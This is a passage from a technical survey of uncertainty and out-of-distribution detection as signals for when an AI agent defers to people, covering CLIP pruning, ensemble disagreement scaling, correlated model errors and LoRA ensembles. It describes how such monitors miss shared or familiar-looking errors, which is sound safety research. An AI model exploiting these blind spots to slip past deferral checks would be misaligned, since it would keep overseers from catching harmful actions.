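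To measure how much of CLIP's accuracy depends on such images, Mayilvahanan and colleagues combined about 200 million deduplicated LAION images with ImageNet's training set. For each test sketch, they found the most similar ImageNet image and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch. This removed 8.3 million images and left a dataset no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet is. They then retrained CLIP from scratch on the rest.

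Retraining CLIP without close matches to the test images lowered its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 50.2 to 44.8 per cent. The same procedure for ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions, lowered accuracy from 72.9 to 69.5 per cent. A model trained only on ImageNet that matched the retrained CLIP on ordinary photographs would typically classify only about 14 per cent of the sketches correctly. Close matches to the test images therefore explain little of CLIP's advantage over such models.

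But the deletions left other images in the same style. A follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), found that the dataset pruned for six tests at once still contained at least 12 million renditions. When CLIP was trained on 57 million natural images without any known renditions, it did significantly worse on sketches and paintings. CLIP can handle a particular sketch without having seen close matches to it, but it benefits a great deal from having seen other sketches. Whether a test image counts as new therefore depends on whether it is compared with individual training images or with the styles they include.

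Even style was hard to define. The 2023 paper did not remove all sketches because it was unclear whether tattoos, or small drawings on objects in photographs, should count. The follow-up used texture as the criterion and counted images with simplified or flat textures as renditions. Its classifiers left about a quarter of the LAION images as ambiguous at their ordinary settings and 64 per cent at the strict settings used to build the clean datasets.

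### New combinations of familiar parts

An input can also be new even when each of its parts is familiar. The 2023 pruning removed the dog sketches closest to those in the test set, but the training data still included sketches of other animals and dog photographs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues leave open whether CLIP combined the two.

Agents constantly encounter new combinations of familiar parts. A thousand commands, a thousand project layouts and a thousand server configurations make a billion combinations, and no dataset covers them all. Most new combinations are harmless because the parts don't affect each other. A database migration, for example, runs the same way whatever the colour of the website. But if a staging server secretly shares its database with the live shop, a routine reset destroys customer records. A new combination is therefore a poor reason to defer unless the detector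 can also identify which parts interact.

Mahalanobis distance can detect an unusual pair of activations, but it can miss a new combination of three. Suppose a network has three activations, and the reference data consist of these four points, equally often:

(1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1), (−1, −1, 1).

Each activation has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and no two are correlated, so the score is the sum of their squares. All four familiar points score 3, and so does (1, 1, −1), which never occurs in the reference data. To detect it, the network would have to encode the three-way combination in another activation.

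### Familiar images outside the task

Pretraining can also mislead a detector whose reference distribution is a narrow task. *Can Pre-Trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?* (Miyai, Yu et al., 2023) tested this with networks that were pretrained on ImageNet and then frozen, except for a final layer trained to classify CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Some of the OOD images came from 30 ImageNet classes, excluding any that overlapped with the task. These images were familiar because the networks had seen many like them in pretraining, though not the exact images. Other OOD images were small and blurry, unlike anything in ImageNet.

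Some networks had learned from ImageNet's labels and others without labels, through self-supervised methods such as iBOT and DINO. The table gives results for a small Vision Transformer, with CIFAR-100 as the task and the highest class probability as the score.

| Pretraining | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | AUROC, unfamiliar OOD images (resized scenes) | AUROC, familiar OOD images |
|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | 75.7% | 0.739 | 0.895 |
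| iBOT, without labels | 78.5% | 0.797 | 0.555 |
| DINO, without labels | 76.5% | 0.782 | 0.566 |

The self-supervised networks were slightly more accurate on the task and better at detecting the unfamiliar scenes, but they were barely better than chance at detecting images like those in their own pretraining data. Miyai and colleagues' explanation is that pretraining with labels packs each class into a tight cluster, which tends to stay outside the regions that the final layer assigns to the task's classes. Self-supervised pretraining scatters the images of a class, so some fall inside those regions and get confident labels. The comparison favours the networks pretrained with labels, though, because their labels covered the classes used as OOD data.

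The choice of score also matters. With DICE, a newer score that still relies on the final layer, the AUROC on familiar OOD images rose from 0.717 to 0.967 for one self-supervised network, but only from 0.492 to 0.637 for another. Miyai and colleagues recommend ignoring the final layer and measuring how far the new image's pretrained activations are from those of the task's examples. They report that this detects familiar OOD images with various kinds of pretraining. A score based on distance from the task's examples, instead of confidence in the task's labels, can therefore place an input far from the task even when the model learned a lot about such inputs in pretraining.

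### OODBench and the move from novelty to difficulty

Since nobody can check which categories a closed model has seen, Lin, Bai and colleagues define OOD using the scores of two models that match images with text, CLIP and BLIP-2. Each case in their benchmark, *OODBench*, pairs an image with an object that is in it. A model flags the pair as OOD if it scores the correct label below 0.05 or scores another label higher. This tends to pick out objects in the background or in unusual forms. Pairs that both models flag are "hard", and pairs that only one flags are "simple".

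Some human checks and random sampling left about 40,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a picture contains a certain object. Guessing would get 50 per cent right. GPT-4o correctly answered 92.0 per cent of the in-distribution pairs, 73.4 per cent of the simple OOD pairs and 65.1 per cent of the hard OOD pairs. Gemini's results were 91.1, 71.8 and 63.5 per cent. Both models are older, but the argument about definitions doesn't depend on their age.

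Lin, Bai and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that these pairs are OOD. For open models, they looked for matching pairs in the training data, and 49 of 50 models met their threshold of at most 5 per cent overlap. For closed models, they relied on the drop in accuracy. That is close to circular, because they had selected pairs that two models find hard, and other models are likely to find them hard too. An input can also be hard without being OOD, such as a pedestrian half hidden behind a parked van, which is a common sight in any city.

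The threshold for counting a question as OOD is also a choice. In one comparison, lowering it from 0.05 to 0.005 reduced the number of hard OOD questions from 9,882 to 4,274, while Llama 3.2 Vision's accuracy on them stayed at about 59 per cent. More than half of the hard questions lost their OOD status, with no sign that they were easier than those that kept it.

Difficulty may well be more useful than novelty to an agent deciding when to defer. But OODBench measures only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether any uncertainty score rises on the pairs that models get wrong.

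### Unusual features and uncertain labels

Li and colleagues' objection to measuring distance in activations also applies to confidence. Low confidence means the model does not strongly favor any one label, not that the input came from another distribution.

Classifiers can be unsure about familiar data and confident about unfamiliar data. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects and fit several labels, so classifiers are unsure about them even though they come from the familiar dataset. When Li and colleagues compared these photographs with images from unfamiliar classes, confidence-based scores had an AUROC of only about 0.6. Classifiers were also as confident about pictures of striped textures as about familiar images. For language, Li and colleagues tested a BART model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A threshold that accepted 95 per cent of the familiar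 sentence pairs also accepted more than 90 per cent of the pairs from two other datasets.

Judging whether an input x came from outside a reference distribution also requires specifying the other source it might have come from, because by Bayes' rule the odds depend on p(x | other source) / p(x | reference). Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar data follow a normal distribution with mean 0, unfamiliar data follow one with mean 2, and both have a variance of 1. The values 3 and −3 are equally rare in the familiar data. But 3 is about 55 times as probable under the unfamiliar source as under the familiar one, while −3 is about 1/3,000 as probable.

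The best reply is that whether to defer depends on the risk of a mistake. An agent that does badly on rare inputs has a reason to defer on both 3 and −3. SNLI, one of the two datasets in the BART test, uses the same three labels as BART's training data, so the model's confidence there may be justified. It is also sensible for a model to defer on a photograph with several objects if it may pick the wrong one. Guerin and colleagues had already argued that researchers should judge monitors by how many wrong predictions they catch, because good OOD results can give a false impression of safety.

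This reply answers only part of the objection. A classifier with labels only for cats, aeroplanes and trucks cannot label a dog correctly, so a confident prediction is a failure under any definition of OOD. An agent makes the same kind of error when it mistakes an unfamiliar command for a familiar one. Richer pretraining makes such errors less common, as Li and colleagues accept, but it doesn't make the remaining ones detectable.

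Li and colleagues also argue that epistemic uncertainty is the wrong measure. With unlimited familiar data, a Bayesian classifier of cats and dogs becomes certain of its parameters, so it has no epistemic uncertainty even about a picture of an aeroplane. In their experiment, a single layer trained on fixed features became worse at detecting OOD images as the data grew. But this happens because familiar data can determine every parameter of such a small model. Cohen and Hutter's agent keeps rival world-models that no familiar observation can rule out, so it stays cautious about unprecedented events however much familiar data it sees. The objection therefore applies more strongly to the approximations that people can compute than to epistemic uncertainty itself.

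They advise deciding whether a system should handle unfamiliar inputs or flag them. Training a classifier to be unsure about outliers improved detection on most of their tests with new classes, but it cut accuracy by more than 10 per cent on altered versions of familiar images. A hospital would usually prefer a model that can handle images from a new scanner to one that flags them all.

### Defining novelty by an approved range of use

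Developers can avoid much of this difficulty by choosing a narrow reference distribution. The 2021 survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* requires that the definition of the distribution fit the application. For an agent, developers could collect examples of the requests it is supposed to handle, fit a detector to them, and have the agent defer on everything else.

Defining "out-of-distribution" relative to an approved range of requests makes the question answerable again. The developer has the reference data, can inspect them, and can test the detector on requests that are deliberately out of scope. Barkley and colleagues' virtual-assistant test works this way. The agent also has a reason to defer outside the approved range, whether or not the model is competent there, because nobody has checked how the agent behaves there. The definition no longer depends on the undisclosed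 pretraining data, although those data still shape the model's activations.

However, much of a general agent's value lies outside any such range. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 requests fall outside the range, and that the agent would fail on 5 per cent of those and 2 per cent of the rest. Deferring on all 300 would prevent 15 failures, with 20 interruptions for each one prevented, but the 14 failures inside the range would still happen. The shop's altered migration could easily be one of those 14. Checking only whether a request is in range also misses the unfamiliar states that an agent's own actions create halfway through a task.

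Adding more tasks to the approved range can reduce interruptions, but it can also make the detector worse at spotting unfamiliar inputs. Suppose one approved task produces activations around −10 and another around 10, each with a variance of 1. Together they have a mean of 0 and a variance of 101. An input at 0 is ten standard deviations from both tasks, but its Mahalanobis distance from the combined mean is 0, so it gets the most familiar score possible.

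Using a separate mean for each task would fix this, as would measuring the distance to the nearest example. But an action would then count as familiar if it resembled examples from any approved task, even one unrelated to the current job. Deleting tables is routine when an agent clears out old test data, so the same deletion during a migration could pass as familiar. To catch it, the developer would have to compare each action only with examples of the current task. That requires a list of tasks and examples of each, and a general agent is supposed to be useful without such a list.

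## Does disagreement between models shrink as they grow?

Developers can measure ensemble disagreement without a list of tasks or familiar examples, because they can compare the members' predictions on any input, including requests nobody foresaw. Larger models disagree less, but in language models the decline is slow, and disagreement seems to make up a growing share of what the models have yet to learn. The members still share most of their ignorance, though, and comparing their predictions can't reveal the shared part.

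### Two models and a yes/no question

The usual measure of disagreement is the mutual information between the prediction and the choice of ensemble member:

I = H(average prediction) − average of H(each member's prediction).

H is entropy, which measures how undecided a prediction is. For a yes/no question with probability p of "yes", H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). This is 1 bit when p is 50 per cent and 0 when the prediction is certain. Suppose two models estimate the chance that `make migrate` will delete data:

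| | First model | Second model | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both unsure | 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Opposed | 99% | 1% | 1 bit | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits |
| Both confident | 1% | 1% | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits | 0 |

Only the mutual information distinguishes the first two rows. In the third row, it is 0 even if the command does delete data, so a trigger based on disagreement would allow the command to run.

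### Why ensembles of ensembles stop disagreeing

*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) examines ensembles whose members are themselves ensembles. Suppose that on some input, half of all training runs produce a model that predicts 99 per cent and half produce one that predicts 1 per cent. The mutual information across many such models is about 0.92 bits. If the models are divided into groups of 100 and the predictions in each group are averaged, nearly all the averages lie close to 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, and the mutual information between groups is about 0.007 bits.

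Grouping the models does not change how much the individual models disagree. Total disagreement is the sum of disagreement between groups and disagreement within them, and after grouping, almost all of it is within them. As the groups grow without limit, their averages approach the same value, so the disagreement between groups goes to zero. Kirsch calls this "epistemic uncertainty collapse".

The decline in disagreement isn't specific to neural networks. Kirsch fitted small networks to four noisy points from a sine curve and found that disagreement between groups of these networks shrank as the groups grew, even in the gaps between the points, where the models had the least reason for confidence. Random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, showed the same decline as the number of trees increased.

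In a larger test, Kirsch divided 24 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 into groups of increasing size, from 24 single classifiers to two groups of twelve. (The paper describes the classifiers as ResNet-50s in one place and as Wide-ResNet-28-1s, a different design, in another.) Larger groups disagreed less with one another about the house numbers in SVHN, and the AUROC for detecting those images slowly fell. The fall was modest, though Kirsch points out that it was about as large as the difference between leading detectors and simple confidence scores. Some of the fall may have come from having fewer groups to compare at larger sizes.

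### Does a wide network contain an ensemble?

Kirsch suggests that a wide network may already be an ensemble, which would make an ensemble of wide networks an ensemble of ensembles. Each layer adds up the outputs of many units, and many image networks also average over regions of the picture. If those parts act like separate models, a wider network averages over more of them, so two wide networks will disagree less than two narrow ones. Kirsch also points to mathematical results showing that infinitely wide networks, under suitable conditions, end up making the same predictions whatever weights they start from. Kirsch acknowledges that the link between those results and networks of ordinary size is speculative.

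Kirsch tested the effect of width by training ensembles of ten small networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and widening the networks up to 128-fold. The OOD images were pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST.

| Width | Mean disagreement on digits | Mean disagreement on clothing | AUROC for detecting clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.040 | 0.228 | 0.824 |
| 4× | 0.023 | 0.192 | 0.840 |
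| 32× | 0.011 | 0.110 | 0.847 |
| 128× | 0.010 | 0.110 | 0.848 |

Disagreement fell on both kinds of image, while accuracy on the digits stayed between 98 and 99 per cent. The AUROC still rose slightly, so the ranking can improve while all the scores shrink. Disagreement fell by about half on the clothing but by three quarters on the digits, which raised the ratio of clothing disagreement to the digit average from about 6 to more than 11.

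A deferral threshold of 0.15 would be well below the average disagreement on clothing for the narrowest networks and well above it for the widest. A developer who moves to a larger model therefore has to choose the threshold again, even if disagreement ranks inputs as well as before.

The ranking can also get worse as networks grow. According to Kirsch, an earlier study by Fellaji and Pennerath found that detection got significantly worse as similar networks grew when they were trained on CIFAR-10 instead of MNIST. In the MNIST test, the entropy of the averaged prediction, which ignores whether the members agree, had a slightly higher AUROC than disagreement at every width.

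To look for the hidden ensemble inside one wide MNIST network, Kirsch then trained ten masks to differ as much as possible while still recognizing digits. Each mask kept some rows and columns of the network's weights. The ten resulting sub-networks disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained networks of the same width. This only weakly supports the hypothesis, because training the masks to differ may have created the disagreement instead of uncovering it. Kirsch accepts that the experiments don't prove that hidden ensembles cause the collapse.

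Disagreement can also disappear for reasons unrelated to size. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy, 2026) tested networks that make predictions about graphs, such as molecules or road networks, by repeatedly combining each node's information with that of its neighbours. On three classification tasks, ensembles of five gave the correct labels less than 1 per cent more probability than a single network did, whereas the gain in well-known computer-vision results was about 20 per cent. Ensembles of ten did no better. On a road network, an ensemble's forecasts of traffic speed were so overconfident that they scored worse than one constant forecast for every road. Vieira and colleagues link the lack of disagreement to the way these networks smooth out differences between neighbours. Training networks separately therefore doesn't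 guarantee that they will disagree, and developers have to check for disagreement in each architecture.

### Ignorance an ensemble can and can't reveal

Larger models know more, so they should disagree less. This is a problem for deference only if disagreement falls faster than the models' ignorance does.

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, compare the two using the models' loss. A language model's loss on a token is −log of the probability it gave to that token. Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, because a text can often continue in several ways. This irreducible loss, E, is aleatoric. The rest is reducible, and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues treat it as epistemic uncertainty. They then divide the reducible loss of the average member into two parts:

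average member loss − E = (average member loss − pooled loss) + (pooled loss − E).

The first part is the spread, which can be measured from the ensemble because pooling the members' predictions removes it. The second part can't be measured this way because it remains after pooling. All the members share it, for example because they have too few parameters or learned from the same incomplete data.

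Three 9.7-billion-parameter models from Delphi, an open research family, had an average loss of 0.446 nats per byte on recent web text (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Pooling their predictions reduced the loss to 0.435. If the irreducible loss is 0.334, the average model still had 0.113 left to learn, of which 0.011 was visible as disagreement between the models and 0.102 was not. Three models understate the disagreement of a very large ensemble, so Ravanbakhsh and colleagues scale the spread up by half, which raises the visible share to 14 per cent.

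Reducible loss equals epistemic uncertainty only if the models are calibrated. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted corrections to the predictions of 45 public models, and none of the corrections reduced the loss by more than 0.34 per cent. Better corrections might reduce it further, but this is reasonable evidence that miscalibration explains little of the loss.

Their main version of spread averages the members' log-probabilities and rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to 1. The score then depends only on the predictions, so an agent could compute it before it knows the outcome. Spread and mutual information are nearly equal when the members' predictions are close, but spread gives more weight to extreme conflicts. For the two opposed models in the `make migrate` example, spread is 2.3 bits and mutual information is 0.92 bits. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that both measures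 decline at similar rates as models grow.

### How fast disagreement shrinks in language models

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured spread on web text collected in August 2026, which most of the models can't have seen in training. They fitted a power law in the number of parameters, N, to each part of the reducible loss. The spread is proportional to N^(−γ) and the invisible loss to N^(−α), so a larger exponent means a faster decline. Like Delphi, Pythia and DataDecide are families of open research models. One DataDecide series was trained on the C4 dataset and the other on Dolma. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained the character-level models themselves. The last two columns are calculated from the exponents.

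| Models | Parameters | Spread exponent γ | Invisible exponent α | Spread left after tenfold growth | Invisible loss left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70–405 million | 0.200 | 0.285 | 63% | 52% |
| DataDecide (C4) | 76 million–1.3 billion | 0.162 | 0.240 | 69% | 57% |
| DataDecide (Dolma) | 191 million–1.3 billion | 0.152 | 0.256 | 70% | 55% |
| Delphi | 0.4–9.7 billion | 0.200 | 0.326 | 63% | 47% |
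| Qwen pairs | 0.5–15 billion | 0.118 | 0.276 | 76% | 53% |
| Character-level | 0.9–170 million | 0.082 | 0.170 | 83% | 68% |

The invisible loss declined faster than the visible loss in every family, so disagreement can shrink while its share of the reducible loss grows. Suppose a pair of models has 100 units of reducible loss, 10 visible as disagreement and 90 invisible, and both parts follow the Qwen exponents. With ten times the parameters, 7.6 visible and 47.7 invisible units remain, so the visible share rises from 10 to about 14 per cent. With a hundred times the parameters, 5.8 visible and 25.3 invisible units remain, and the visible share is about 19 per cent.

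The Qwen result needs some caution because each ensemble pairs a Qwen2.5 model with a Qwen3 model of similar size, so its spread includes differences between two generations of training. Delphi is a cleaner case because its models differ only in their random seeds, and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured eleven sizes. The exponents also depend on which sizes go into the fit. For example, adding two smaller sizes lowers Pythia's spread exponent from 0.200 to 0.138.

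Disagreement also persists on hard tokens, where it is most useful. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues sorted tokens by how uncertain another model was about them, and found that the spread of the Pythia ensembles fell quickly on easy tokens and slowly on hard ones. They suggest this explains the slow overall decline, since hard tokens account for more and more of the remaining disagreement. But some tokens are hard only because many continuations are equally good, so this isn't direct evidence that the ensemble members disagree where they lack knowledge.

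More training data and longer inputs had less effect. In the character-level models, spread changed little after an early phase of training. In three Qwen pairs, spread fell at first as the models saw more of the preceding text, then declined only slightly up to 32,768 tokens. So an agent's long history doesn't necessarily erase disagreement, although these tests used book passages, which contain nothing like an agent's own mistakes.

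The fits only cover models up to about 15 billion parameters. Extrapolating them to a trillion gives a visible share of the reducible loss of 33 per cent for the Qwen pairs and between 13 and 20 per cent for the other families. So even if the trend continues, disagreement would miss most of the reducible loss at that size. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also measured one pair with 671 billion parameters per model, DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1, but did not include it in the fits. Those two models share their early training, which reduces disagreement.

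### The share depends on a number nobody knows

Spread can be measured without knowing the irreducible loss, but its share of ignorance can't. A lower value of E means that more of the models' loss counts as ignorance. This lowers the visible share at every size, and it lowers it most for large models, whose loss is closest to E. The Delphi measurements show how much this matters:

| Assumed irreducible loss (nats per byte) | Visible share, 447 million parameters | Visible share, 9.7 billion parameters |
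|---|---|---|
| 0.334 | 9.3% | 14.4% |
| 0.260 | 7.6% | 8.7% |
| 0.200 | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| 0 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate E, the irreducible loss, at 0.317, with a plausible range from 0.260 to 0.334. The upper end is the lowest loss that any model in their tests achieved on the same text, since the irreducible loss can't be higher than that. The lower end is less certain because it is the lowest value of E that fits the data well if the invisible loss follows a power law, which is an assumption. For the Qwen pairs, the visible share would fall with size only if E were below about 0.144. For the other public families, this threshold is between 0.17 and 0.20. An E of zero is hard to believe because it would mean that a good enough model could predict every word of every web page, but E could be somewhat below 0.260.

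A second method avoids E by using a stronger model as a stand-in for the truth. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how far the members' predictions were from those of a reference model, such as Qwen2.5-72B for the Qwen pairs. The visible share again rose overall in all five families they tested this way. But the reference model also has gaps in its knowledge, and the method doesn't count the gaps it shares with the members as ignorance. This problem grows as the members approach the reference in ability, because the measured ignorance falls towards zero while the real ignorance doesn't. Some of the growth in the visible share could therefore come from the method itself.

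The growing share is therefore plausible but less certain than the slow decline in spread. That decline already matters for a deferral trigger, but a model ten times larger with three quarters of the disagreement still gives a usable score for ranking cases, as long as disagreement is higher where errors are more likely.

### Chess games, molecules and proofs

An agent most needs to defer outside ordinary web text, so Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also measured spread on chess games, chemical formulas written as strings of characters, folk tunes in a text notation, and mathematical proofs in the programming language Lean. Spread was generally higher in these domains than on web text, sometimes several times as high. It still fell roughly as a power law as the models grew, though the rate depended on the domain.

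This is encouraging, because an ensemble that had merely learned to agree would not disagree more on specialized material. But the models may well have seen such material in training, and chess games may be harder to predict than web pages. The results are also averages over 32 passages per domain, so they don't show whether the members disagreed on the particular moves or proof steps they got wrong, which a trigger would have to detect.

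Whether an ensemble is worth its cost also depends on the domain. Two independently trained models cost about twice as much to train and run as one, and a developer could spend that money on a single larger model instead. The larger model usually had lower loss on web text, although its advantage tended to narrow with scale. Many ensembles already had lower loss than the larger model on specialized material.

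The fitted laws imply that ensembles will eventually outperform single models on web text too, but the model size at which this happens is very uncertain. For a pair of Pythia models against one model with twice as many parameters and the same training data, the estimated crossover is between 2.9 trillion and 1,600 trillion parameters per member. For DataDecide models trained on C4, with total training compute held equal, it is between 20 billion and 750 billion. Below the crossover, a developer who wants to use disagreement as a safety signal has to give up some accuracy on ordinary text.

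### Do models from different developers make the same mistakes?

A company deploying a model could compare existing models instead of training an ensemble. Models from different developers differ in data, architecture and training method, so comparing them might expose errors that models trained with the same recipe share.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often every pair of models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs agreed on average 60 per cent of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33 per cent. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions that mostly had ten options, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

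Suppose two models each get 20 of 100 questions wrong, including 12 that both get wrong. Comparing their answers exposes the 8 errors that only the first model makes, but it misses any error where both models give the same wrong answer. If that happens on 60 per cent of the 12 shared errors, the comparison misses about 7 of the first model's 20 errors. If wrong answers were random, it would miss 4. Checking answers against another developer's model is therefore much better than not checking them.

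More accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies and had different architectures. In Kim and colleagues' statistical model of the Helm results, two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same answer on 60 per cent of the questions both get wrong. If each is one standard deviation more accurate, this rises to about 74 per cent. Coming from the same company adds only 2 percentage points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared company adds about 7 points and a shared architecture about 8, while the same increase in accuracy adds 5. Choosing unrelated models can therefore reduce this agreement, but on Helm it did little to offset the effect of choosing more accurate ones.

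According to Kim and colleagues, *Great Models Think Alike* (Goel et al., 2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a measure of similarity that adjusts for accuracy and takes into account the probabilities that models assign to each answer.

This seems to conflict with the finding that ensembles reveal a growing share of ignorance. Errors in the tests may explain part of the conflict. Suppose the answer key is wrong on 5 questions, and every model is marked wrong for giving the true answer. Two weak models also both get 40 other questions wrong, and give the same wrong answer on half of them. They therefore agree on 25 of 45 apparent errors, or 56 per cent. Two strong models both get only 5 other questions wrong and again agree on half, so their rate is 75 per cent. The strong models look more alike even though they agree on real errors at the same rate.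 Ravanbakhsh and colleagues subtract an estimate of the loss that no model could remove, while Kim and colleagues make no equivalent correction.

The two studies also measure different things. Spread is averaged over full probability distributions for every token, and most tokens have no practical consequences. Agreement on wrong answers measures how often models pick the same option when they fail, which is closer to an agent choosing a command. Both results could be true if larger models differ usefully in their probabilities but still tend to prefer the same wrong answer. The leaderboard models are older than today's leading ones, and neither study compared agents' actions, so it is still unknown how often current agents from different developers would run the same harmful command.

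Shared errors also affect the choice of mentor. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models and found that this overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the grader had made the same mistake. A stronger model could approve an agent's error in the same way when the agent defers to it.

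## Can cheap ensembles built from one pretrained model replace independent ones?

Estimating uncertainty with five independent models requires five pretraining runs. This is very expensive at frontier scale, so researchers build ensembles from a single pretrained model instead. These cheap ensembles often improve accuracy and calibration on the fine-tuning task. But their members seem to disagree much less than independent models do, and comparing them can't reveal a mistake they all inherited from pretraining.

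### How LoRA ensembles work

Fine-tuning takes far less compute than pretraining, but full copies of a model still take up a lot of memory. *LoRA Ensembles for Large Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph, 2023) gives the example of LLaMA-13B, a 13-billion-parameter Meta model that occupies 25 GB. Five fine-tuned copies would occupy 125 GB. With low-rank adaptation (LoRA), each ensemble member adds only a 30 MB adapter to the shared base model, so five members fit in about 25.2 GB.

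Suppose one layer of a model multiplies its input by a matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Full fine-tuning adjusts all 16,777,216 entries. LoRA leaves W unchanged and learns two thin matrices, B with 4,096 rows and r columns, and A with r rows and 4,096 columns. The layer then uses

W + BA.

If the rank r is 8, A and B together have 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 entries, 1/256 as many as W. But the adapter can change the layer's output in only eight directions.

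To build an ensemble, developers fill each member's A with different random numbers and its B with zeros. BA is then zero, so every member starts with the pretrained model's predictions. The members' predictions diverge during fine-tuning because their random numbers differ and they see the training examples in different orders. Wang and colleagues found that either source alone was enough to make an ensemble useful, and that the order of the examples mattered more.

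LoRA saves more memory than computation, since each ensemble member still needs its own pass through the model. *LoRA-Ensemble* (Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues, 2024) compared 16 adapters on one image classifier with 16 fully fine-tuned copies. The adapters needed about 14 times fewer parameters and 9 times less memory to run, but training took about as long.

### Bayesian adapters, last layers and epinets

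A Bayesian treatment of LoRA can start from one trained adapter. The Laplace approximation treats the training loss around the adapter's weights as a bowl and measures how sharply it curves in each direction. If moving a weight by δ raises the total loss by ½hδ², the method gives that weight a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/√h. The standard deviation is 0.1 when h = 100 and 1 when h = 1, because in a flatter direction a wider range of values fits the data almost equally well. The variation in predictions across this distribution is the uncertainty estimate. It covers only the region around one solution and may miss different solutions elsewhere.

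Mühlematter and colleagues compared a LoRA ensemble with the Laplace method on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews that a model must rate as positive or negative. The ensemble was more accurate and answered more than ten times as fast, while the Laplace method was marginally better calibrated.

Ensemble members can use even fewer resources if they share everything except the last layer. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes an ensemble of ten reward models, which score the quality of a language model's answers. All ten use the same frozen version of Gemma-2B, a small Google model, and each has its own final layer. Together, these layers have 20,480 trainable parameters. The ensemble takes up 9.34 GB, compared with roughly 90 GB for ten separate models.

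But like a distance-based detector, a last-layer ensemble can only respond to differences that the frozen network already encodes. Last layers trained on the same data also tend towards the same solution, because the usual loss for a single linear layer has no separate local minima. In Mühlematter and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, a last-layer ensemble's results barely varied between runs, and it was 73.4 per cent accurate, compared with 76.6 per cent for a single fine-tuned network.

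Osband, Wen and colleagues proposed the epinet, a small network attached to a large one, in *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021). The epinet takes an extra random input z, and each value of z gives a somewhat different prediction, as if it came from a different model. An ordinary ensemble is the special case in which z is the number identifying which member makes the prediction (*Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks*, 2023).

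Osband and colleagues judge such networks by their joint predictions, the probabilities they give to combinations of outcomes. Suppose an agent has to run the same unfamiliar command on two databases, with a 50 per cent chance of deleting the data in each. If the doubt is about what the command does, it will delete the data in both or neither, so the chance of losing both is 50 per cent. If each deletion depends on a separate coin toss, the chance of losing both is 25 per cent. The predictions for each database alone are the same in both cases, so only the joint prediction shows whether the doubt is epistemic, as in the first case, or aleatoric, as in the second.

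By this measure, Osband and colleagues report that a network with an epinet outperforms ensembles of hundreds of members with orders of magnitude less computation. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) also reports that epinets make far better joint predictions than ensembles, with little more computation than the base network alone. The advantage is less clear for single inputs. On CIFAR-100, Mühlematter and colleagues found an epinet less well calibrated than an ensemble of fully fine-tuned copies. The epinet was also slightly worse at recognizing CIFAR-10 images as out-of-distribution, but better at recognizing images of house numbers as such.

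### Results on the fine-tuned task

Most studies of LoRA ensembles report expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, researchers group answers by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps. If a model is 90 per cent confident in each of ten answers and seven are right, that group's gap is 0.2.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned five adapters for LLaMA-13B on each of six sets of multiple-choice questions. Averaging the adapters' predictions usually gave considerably better accuracy and calibration than using a single adapter. The table compares these ensembles with last-layer ensembles.

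| Questions | Training questions | LoRA accuracy | LoRA ECE | Last-layer accuracy | Last-layer ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | over 8,000 | 83% | 0.06 | 52% | 0.06 |
| OpenBookQA | 4,957 | 85% | 0.07 | 48% | 0.12 |
| ARC, easy | 2,249 | 86% | 0.09 | 72% | 0.06 |
| ARC, challenge | 1,119 | 69% | 0.19 | 48% | 0.15 |
| MMLU social sciences | 397 | 60% | 0.28 | 46% | 0.19 |
| MMLU STEM | 411 | 41% | 0.40 | 32% | 0.25 |

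The LoRA ensembles were worst calibrated on the two smallest training sets, where the members should disagree most because the data leave the most uncertainty about the task. On the STEM questions, an ECE of 0.40 with 41 per cent accuracy implies an average confidence of about 81 per cent, assuming the ensemble was overconfident at every confidence level. Averaged predictions can't be that confident if the members often favour different answers. The ensemble's loss on these questions was 4.04, compared with 1.39 for assigning each of the four options a 25 per cent probability. Strong weight decay, which pulls part of each adapter towards zero, prevented such extreme losses, but ensembling alone did not.

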